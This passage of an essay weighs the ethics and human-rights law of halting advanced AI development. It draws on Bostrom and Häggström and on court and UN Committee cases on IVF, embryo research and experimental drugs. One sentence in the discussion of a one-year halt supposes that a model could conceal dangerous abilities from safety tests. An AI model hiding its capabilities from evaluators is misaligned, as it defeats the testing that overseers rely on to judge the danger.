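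Bostrom then argues that governments should move faster than a simple average of everyone's interests would suggest. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The sick and the old have less to lose from a catastrophe, and they can't wait for the odds to improve. Bostrom considers the objection that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

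This is a strong argument on behalf of the dying, and it may apply to the teacher as well. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. But in his model everyone gets the longer life, and a commenter asked whether that was likely. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. The teacher would face the same danger as everyone else and get almost none of the benefit. A government that wants to speed up AI for the sake of the worse-off therefore has to make sure they get the treatments.

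The tenfold weight doesn't apply when a person weighs the two dangers only for herself. She has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying in an AI catastrophe merely because the first would violate a positive right and the second a negative one. The weight concerns what other people may do to her. It would not matter if everyone agreed to take the risk, since people can waive their right not to be endangered.

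### Accepting a risk for someone else

The comparison with surgery works best when there is only one patient, who decides whether to have the operation and is the one who dies if it fails. If an AI launch fails, everyone dies, including people who were healthy and people who said no. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that his analysis can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it. That is true, but it leaves open whether anyone may make this decision for the whole world.

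The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a different comparison, in which you are in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse the offer, but AI developers don't ask the people they put at risk.

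The example makes the choice too easy, because the passengers would gain only five minutes. Suppose instead that one of them is bleeding to death and the hospital is on the other side. Jumping would raise her chance of living from almost nothing to 99 percent, and she begs the driver to do it. Many people would think the others selfish if they refused, but it is less clear that the driver may jump without their consent. An ambulance driver may impose some risk on strangers to save a dying patient, but the risk to each stranger is normally far smaller than 1 percent.

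Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want to endanger those families for the chance of a cure. Some patients would surely say yes, but they could consent only to the risk to themselves, and even a parent's authority to accept risks for a child has limits.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that asking every person on Earth for permission would amount to a ban. He proposes that developers should need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that many people share the preferences in Bostrom's model. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, and people who are already dying might answer quite differently.

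A majority vote would give the decision some legitimacy, and democracies already decide about other shared dangers this way, such as nuclear power stations. But a right gives the minority little protection if a majority can waive it, so a vote alone shouldn't decide whether everyone takes the risk.

The patient can make the same point about a halt. If a majority votes to stop AI research, she may die because of a decision she opposed and didn't consent to. Whether that wrongs her depends on what kind of right she has. People need others' consent to endanger them, but not normally to refrain from helping them. If the halt only withholds help, developers must justify going ahead without the teacher's consent, but the government doesn't need the patient's consent to stop them. If the halt is closer to killing, both halting and continuing endanger people who have refused the danger. A vote might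 then be the fairest way to decide, but the losers would still have a complaint.

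## How have courts and UN bodies judged bans on science, and would an AI pause pass their tests?

The closest legal precedents for a halt on AI come from medicine. Courts and the UN Committee have decided cases about a ban on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), two attempts to donate embryos to research, and dying patients' demand for untested drugs. The people who brought these cases argued that the state had kept them from something that science offered or might one day offer. None of them complained as a scientist.

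### A ban on IVF

Costa Rica authorised IVF by decree in 1995. In March 2000 its constitutional court annulled the decree because IVF leads to the loss of embryos, whose right to life it considered absolute. Some couples had to break off their treatment. Ileana Henchoz and Miguel Yamuni travelled to Spain and then to Colombia to continue theirs, without success.

In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of nine couples affected by Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation. The court used the right to benefit from science to interpret the rights to private life and to found a family. It concluded that states may not impose disproportionate or unnecessary restrictions on the medical technology people need for their reproductive choices. It did not find a separate violation of the right to science.

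Costa Rica argued that it had not banned IVF, because doctors could still use any method that put no embryos at risk. The court found that no such method existed, so the condition amounted to a ban. A government that allowed AI training only after developers had proved it perfectly safe could expect a court to treat that condition as a ban too.

The court found that Costa Rica had interfered by stopping the couples from deciding whether to try IVF. It did not count their childlessness as the interference, because nobody could know whether IVF would have given them children. This reasoning helps the patient's case, since she can't prove that AI would have cured her either. But the couples had a real decision to make about a treatment that clinics already offered, and nobody has offered her anything yet.

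The court then weighed the harm to the couples, which it considered severe, against the protection of embryos, which it considered "very slight" because embryos also die in natural pregnancies. One expert testified that seven or eight of every ten naturally conceived embryos die. Another put the natural loss at around 30 percent and the loss in IVF at around 90 percent. The court didn't choose between these estimates and instead relied on the fact that both processes lose embryos. This reasoning was weak, since the difference between 30 and 90 percent would matter greatly to anyone who values embryos. The court had a stronger basis for holding that the American Convention's right to life doesn't cover an embryo before implantation.

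Opponents of a halt in only one country could use the argument about natural losses. They could say that the halt protects the teacher very little if foreign companies will train equally dangerous models anyway. The government would then have to show how much danger its own halt removes, not merely that AI is dangerous.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said the case was not about a right of access to IVF, yet it ordered Costa Rica to lift the ban and gradually offer IVF through its public health system. It based the order to offer IVF on non-discrimination, having found that the ban affected some people more, including those who couldn't afford to go abroad. It awarded $5,000 in costs to each of eight people who had travelled for treatment, but it refused to make the state pay for medical care that the couples would have had to buy even without the ban.

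### Embryos for research

In 2002 Adelina Parrillo and her partner had five embryos frozen at a clinic in Rome. He died the next year in a bomb attack in Iraq. She decided not to have the embryos implanted and asked the clinic to release them for research into hard-to-cure diseases. The clinic refused because Italy's Law 40 of 2004 forbids experiments on human embryos and punishes them with two to six years in prison.

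In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Parrillo's complaint by 16 votes to one. The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to science, so she had relied on free expression, property and private life. The court dismissed the free-expression complaint, her argument for freedom of research, at a preliminary stage. It also held that embryos are not possessions, and restated that future income becomes a possession only once someone has earned it or is definitely due to receive it. An AI company would therefore struggle to claim the profits of an untrained model as its property.

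On the remaining claim, about private life, the judges accepted that the choice of what to do with her embryos was part of Parrillo's private life, but they did not consider donating them to research one of its core rights. They therefore gave Italy a wide *margin of appreciation*, the room the court leaves national authorities to decide for themselves. European countries also disagreed on the question. Of the 40 the court had information on, 17 allowed research on embryonic cell lines, and a few banned it completely.

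Italy's parliament had heard from doctors, specialists and associations before it passed the law, and the court gave it credit for considering both sides. Parrillo pointed out that Italian scientists could work on cell lines from embryos destroyed abroad, which made the law look inconsistent. The court replied that this didn't directly affect her.

Her claim was negative, since she asked only that the state let her donate her embryos, and it received little protection. A patient's survival matters more than a wish to donate embryos, but the patient's link to the research is less direct. Italy's dispute was mainly about the moral status of an embryo, on which judges have no special authority, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about what a model will do. A court might examine a government's evidence of danger more closely than its view of when life begins, but it might also defer on technical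 forecasts, as the German court did in *Kalkar*.

The Committee considered the same Italian law in *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (*Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol of the Covenant*, 2019). S.C. carried a hereditary disorder that deforms the bones. In 2009 a clinic produced ten embryos for her and her partner and could test six of them. Only one was free of the disorder, and it had little chance of implanting. When she tried to refuse the transfer, the clinic told her the law required it and she would face legal consequences, according to UN News (2019). She gave in and later miscarried.

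The couple wanted to donate the other nine embryos to research, and the clinic refused. Italy's constitutional court declined to intervene in 2016. It said the issue divided lawyers, scientists and society, and that parliament should balance the embryo's rights against the right to benefit from science.

The couple made almost the same complaint as the patient. They argued that Italy's ban on embryo research had slowed the search for a cure for S.C.'s disorder, and so violated their right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress under Article 15(1)(b). They also argued that Italy had kept them from taking part in research by donating their embryos, and had neglected its duty to develop science under Article 15(2). They said Article 15(3) lets a state restrict research only to protect other rights, and that there were none to protect because the embryos would never grow.

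The Committee found a violation of S.C.'s right to health because the clinic had transferred the embryo without her valid consent, according to the American Society of International Law. It declared the complaint about research inadmissible, so it did not rule on whether the research ban breached Article 15. Whether a state violates the right to science by slowing the search for a cure remains undecided.

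One procedural issue in the case was whether S.C. and her partner counted as victims. A patient who complained about an AI halt would face the same question and have a weaker claim. The couple had a particular disease in mind and nine embryos to offer, while the patient would have no part in the halted research. An AI researcher whose project became illegal could show much more easily that they were a victim.

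### Dying patients and untested drugs

Abigail Burroughs, an American student with cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after trying to get experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on behalf of terminally ill patients. It wanted them to be free to buy drugs that had passed the first, limited stage of human safety testing but lacked FDA approval. It didn't ask the government to pay for the drugs or to make companies sell them, so its claim was about as purely negative as a patient's claim can be.

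A panel of judges agreed with the Alliance in 2006, but the full appeals court reversed that decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Under the Constitution's due process guarantee, which was also at issue in Joshua DeShaney's case, American courts give strong protection only to rights deeply rooted in the nation's history. The majority found a long tradition of regulating drugs for safety, but no tradition of access to experimental drugs. The FDA therefore needed only a rational reason for its policy, and the court accepted protecting patients from unsafe drugs as such a reason.

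The dissenting judges instead described the right as a right to try to save one's own life, and traced it to old rules such as self-defence. The description mattered a great deal because a right to try to save your life sounds much older than a right to use unapproved drugs, although the patients wanted the same thing under either name.

The Alliance also relied on the rule against preventing a rescue, which had helped the victim's son in *Soldano*. The majority replied that the rule protects *necessary* aid, and that nobody had shown these drugs to be safe, let alone effective. A cure that depends on an AI model that nobody has trained yet is even further from being necessary aid.

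The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result by a narrow majority in *Hristozov v. Bulgaria* (2012), even though a Canadian company had offered the cancer patients its experimental product for free. So a patient can prove that the government blocked her access to a treatment and still lose. In an American court, her positive claim would probably fail under *DeShaney* and her negative claim under *Abigail Alliance*.

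She might do better with legislators. In 2018 the US Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets many terminally ill patients take such drugs without the FDA's permission. The act gave patients roughly the negative right that the court had declined to find in the Constitution, but no positive right, because manufacturers can still refuse to supply the drugs.

### The Committee's conditions for limiting science

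The Committee has gone further than any of these courts in explaining when a state may restrict science. Article 4 of the Covenant requires a limit to have a basis in law, serve the general welfare and fit the nature of the right. In General Comment 25 the Committee adds that a limit must respect the right's core obligations and be proportionate. To be proportionate, a limit must be the least restrictive measure that could achieve the aim, and its burdens on people's rights must not outweigh its benefits.

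A government has to prefer a milder measure only if that measure is "reasonably capable" of achieving the same aim, so it doesn't have to try every milder one first.

The Committee accepts limits on the products of science for safety, and limits on the research process, especially to protect research participants. It applies its strict burden of justification only to limits on the content of research. It presumes against backward steps, but a state may take one if it shows that the step is necessary and proportionate, keeps it in place only as long as needed, and makes sure that it doesn't fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people.

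A supporter of the halt can make a stronger case under the Committee's version of the precautionary principle. It covers "unacceptable harm", which means harm that threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate consideration of the rights of the people affected. An AI catastrophe could meet all four criteria.

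But the Committee calls precaution controversial when states apply it to research itself. It says states apply the principle more broadly to the *use* of scientific results, and that precaution should not "hinder and prevent scientific progress". AI training is hard to classify as only research or only use. A physicist can study a reaction on paper long before anyone builds a bomb, but an AI company that finishes a training run has already made the thing people fear. A government could reasonably treat the largest runs as closer to building a product than to doing research. That would be harder to argue about a theoretical paper on how models learn.

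In doubtful cases, the Committee wants the research's risks and potential made public so that society can decide "whether or not the risks are acceptable". Neither a company's engineers nor a government relying on secret evidence could make that decision alone.

### Looking ahead to both harms and benefits

Donders and Plozza, in *Look before you leap* (2024), ask whether states may act against harms that are only possible. They find that international law has no single duty of anticipation, but that states can build one from the duty to prevent harm, the precautionary principle and *due diligence*, the effort a careful state would make to find and manage risks. Precaution and due diligence each have their own tests of necessity and proportionality. In a passage quoted in *A Duty to Protect from Science*, Donders and Plozza say that a measure should be proportionate to how large, likely and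 irreversible the harm is. A small chance of extinction could therefore justify a stricter measure than a small chance of a local accident. They add that the measure should not disproportionately damage scientific freedom or the benefits of science.

The duties of anticipation that Samantha Besson describes cover benefits as well as harms. A government could comply with them by publishing an assessment before deciding whether to impose a halt. The Committee recommends impact assessments to identify risks early, and these could also estimate which treatments a halt would delay, by how long, and whether exemptions would help. The duties don't determine what the government should then decide.

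Governments already restrict some research because of who might obtain it. *A Duty to Protect from Science* begins with Robert Mo, whom an American court sentenced to three years in prison in 2016 for his part in a conspiracy to steal hybrid corn seed for a Chinese employer. Such cases have led states to adopt *research security* rules, which keep sensitive work from foreign governments and companies. The article argues that the right to science allows these rules because states must both guard against harm from science and avoid overregulating it. The rules must not be arbitrary or discriminatory, and they should restrict science no more than is needed to prevent the harm.

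The author criticises the American "China Initiative", in which the authorities needlessly surveilled many Chinese academics and brought malicious prosecutions. A rule that exempted vetted laboratories from an AI pause but excluded scientists because of their ancestry would have the same fault.

The author also thinks states may restrict access to research to protect their own economies, much as they protect domestic producers in trade. This is harder to accept under the Covenant, because Article 4 allows limits *solely* to promote the general welfare, and protecting one country's AI companies from competition does that only indirectly, at best. A halt would be more likely to pass the test if the government justified it by the danger alone and applied it as strictly to its own companies as to foreign ones.

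### A temporary halt on the largest training runs

Suppose a parliament passes a one-year ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Companies may keep using and selling their existing models, and research on smaller models, including safety research, may continue.

The halt meets the requirement of legality if the threshold is clear. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights criticised Costa Rica's IVF ban partly because people couldn't tell what it forbade. Eight years after the ruling that imposed the ban, a Costa Rican court still thought that doctors could perform IVF if they fertilised one egg at a time. A numerical threshold avoids this problem. Private pressure on companies to stop would not count as law.

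Preventing mass death clearly serves the general welfare. The halt also doesn't interfere with most of the core obligations, because hospitals keep the AI tools they have. One core obligation is to remove research limits that Article 4 doesn't permit, but this adds nothing to the test, because it applies to the halt only if the halt has already failed Article 4.

The hardest step is the search for a less restrictive measure. A company could propose licences, secure facilities, outside safety tests or a rule that applies only when it releases a model. A release rule could come too late to protect the teacher. Safety tests are a serious alternative only if they can detect dangerous abilities in time, which they may not do if a model can conceal them. The outcome depends more on evidence about testing than on any principle of law. If that evidence were evenly divided, the Committee's views would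 give both sides support, the government from its emphasis on precaution and the company from its worry about precaution in research.

The government must then compare burdens with benefits. On the illustrative figures used earlier, if the halt delayed treatments that would save 1% of the people who die in a year, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.0076 percentage points to save more lives than the delay would lose. That requirement is easy to meet if the halt works, but a halt that merely moved the same training to another country might not meet it.

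A limit on the size of a training run mainly restricts the means of research, so the strict burden that applies to limits on its content probably doesn't apply, especially if the government exempts supervised experiments. The presumption against backward steps is easier to rebut because the halt ends after a year unless parliament renews it. Each renewal should require new evidence, because otherwise a series of one-year halts would become a permanent ban that no one had defended.

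Parliament should also hear from patients, researchers and people who fear the models. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to Italy's parliamentary debate, although later referendums on the law, including one to allow more embryo research, failed because too few people voted. A halt a president announced overnight would have a weaker claim to that weight, though a real emergency might excuse a short halt.

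An AI pause would probably pass these tests if the government can show a credible danger that milder rules would not address. The German court in the collider case demanded a coherent account of how the catastrophe would happen, and a government should be able to provide at least that before it stops research.

### An indefinite ban on all advanced AI research

Suppose instead that a parliament bans all research on advanced AI, with no end date. The ban covers academic theory, medical systems and safety research as well as the largest training runs.

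The word "advanced" is so vague that a doctoral student with a small language model could not tell whether she was breaking the law, much as the Costa Rican doctors could not tell whether they were allowed to fertilise a single egg. Parliament could define the word, but a definition broad enough to cover all the research it worried about would also cover a good deal of other research.

The ban's main weakness is that milder measures exist. A limit on large training runs would address most of the danger and still let scientists study small models. They could also look for ways to make large ones safe, which a total ban forbids. Supporters of a long ban reasonably reply that better algorithms could let someone build a dangerous model with much less computing power, so a limit on size might stop working. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty restricts some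 research as well as large training runs. But while this concern justifies restricting research that reduces the computing power needed to build powerful models, it doesn't justify stopping a hospital's work on reading X-rays.

A total ban also limits content, because it forbids scientists from studying a subject, whatever method they use. The government would have to meet the strict burden for every field it closed. It might do so for research meant to build superintelligence, but it could hardly do so for studies of why today's models make mistakes.

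Whether a ban on advanced AI would save more lives than it loses depends on how long it lasts and how many deaths AI would prevent. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, and the ban eliminates a 5 percent risk of extinction. Counting each death equally, the ban would save 410 million lives on average (5 percent of 8.2 billion people), but about 6.2 million people a year would die whom AI would have saved. The losses would overtake the gains after about 66 years. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, this would take about 660 years.

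These sums hold the population steady and leave out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for the ban. They also assume that AI's medical value never grows, which makes the ban look better than it otherwise would. Still, they suggest that a ban's length alone need not make it disproportionate. But a government can't defend a ban that nobody has to reconsider. The Committee allows a backward step only while it is necessary, and a law with no end date or review has no procedure for determining when it stops being necessary.

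An indefinite ban on a narrower subject could have a better chance of passing these tests. Parliament might prohibit the development of superintelligence, exempt medical and safety research, and require itself to review the evidence every two years. It would still need strong proof of the danger, but the law would not fail simply because it covered too much.

### Where the negative and positive readings give different results

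A measure must satisfy both the negative and the positive duties under the right to science, and it can meet either kind while breaching the other.

On the negative reading, a government must justify stopping the research. Generous spending on other medical research can't excuse an indefinite ban, because it doesn't restore the freedom of the scientists who were stopped. On the positive reading, that spending might be enough. States have to make the best available applications of science accessible to patients, as far as their resources allow, and a cure that nobody has discovered isn't available. When the Committee hears an individual complaint about the steps a state has taken, it also asks whether they were reasonable and recognises that a state may choose among different policies. A government with a large and effective programme of medical research could therefore meet its positive duty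 to patients and still violate the freedom of AI researchers.

A one-year halt can produce the opposite result. Suppose the halt passes every test under Article 4, but the government also cuts funding for research into the patient's disease. The halt would remain lawful, but the cut would itself be a backward step, and the patient could complain about it without mentioning AI.

The two readings also suit different complainants. Researchers can easily show that a ban stopped their work. The patient can easily show that she needs a treatment, but *S.C. and G.P.* suggests she would struggle to get a hearing on whether the ban caused her to go without it. She would therefore find it hardest to bring the complaint that best describes her loss, and may have to rely on a researcher's complaint instead.

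### Which countries do these tests bind?

The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Articles 4 and 15 don't bind it. An American patient could cite General Comment 25 to Congress as a respected standard, but she couldn't ask an American court to strike down a halt for breaching the Covenant. The teacher couldn't use the Covenant's precautionary principle to make the United States order a halt either.

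Boggio and Romano explain that individuals can complain to the Committee only about a state that has ratified both the Covenant and the Optional Protocol, the separate treaty that created the complaints procedure. S.C. could bring her case against Italy only because the Protocol had come into force there in 2015. China has ratified the Covenant but not the Protocol. So patients and AI researchers can't bring complaints to the Committee against the United States or China.

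The Committee's decisions on complaints are not legally binding, so they could not force a government to let a paused training run resume. They do contain findings of law and recommendations, and the Committee keeps a case under review until the state has taken satisfactory measures. This may embarrass a government that cares about its record.

An American patient has one international option left. The American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which the countries of the Americas adopted in 1948, gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific discoveries. Boggio and Romano point out that people can bring claims under it to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, whose decisions on them are not binding either. The patient could cite *Artavia Murillo* there, but the court that decided it could not hear her case because the United States hasn't ratified the American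 Convention.

In practice she would have to rely on American law. After *Abigail Alliance*, a federal court would probably ask only whether Congress had a rational reason for the halt, and fear of a catastrophe that many experts take seriously would easily qualify. The AI companies might have stronger arguments, for instance about property or free speech, but those wouldn't concern her right to a cure.

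An Italian patient has better access to the Committee than an American but a weaker complaint, because she could bring one only against Italy. If the United States halted AI training, the order could delay her treatment as much as an American's, but Italy would not have imposed it. Unless Italy had joined the halt by treaty or copied it in its own law, she could complain only that Italy had not given her what she needs.
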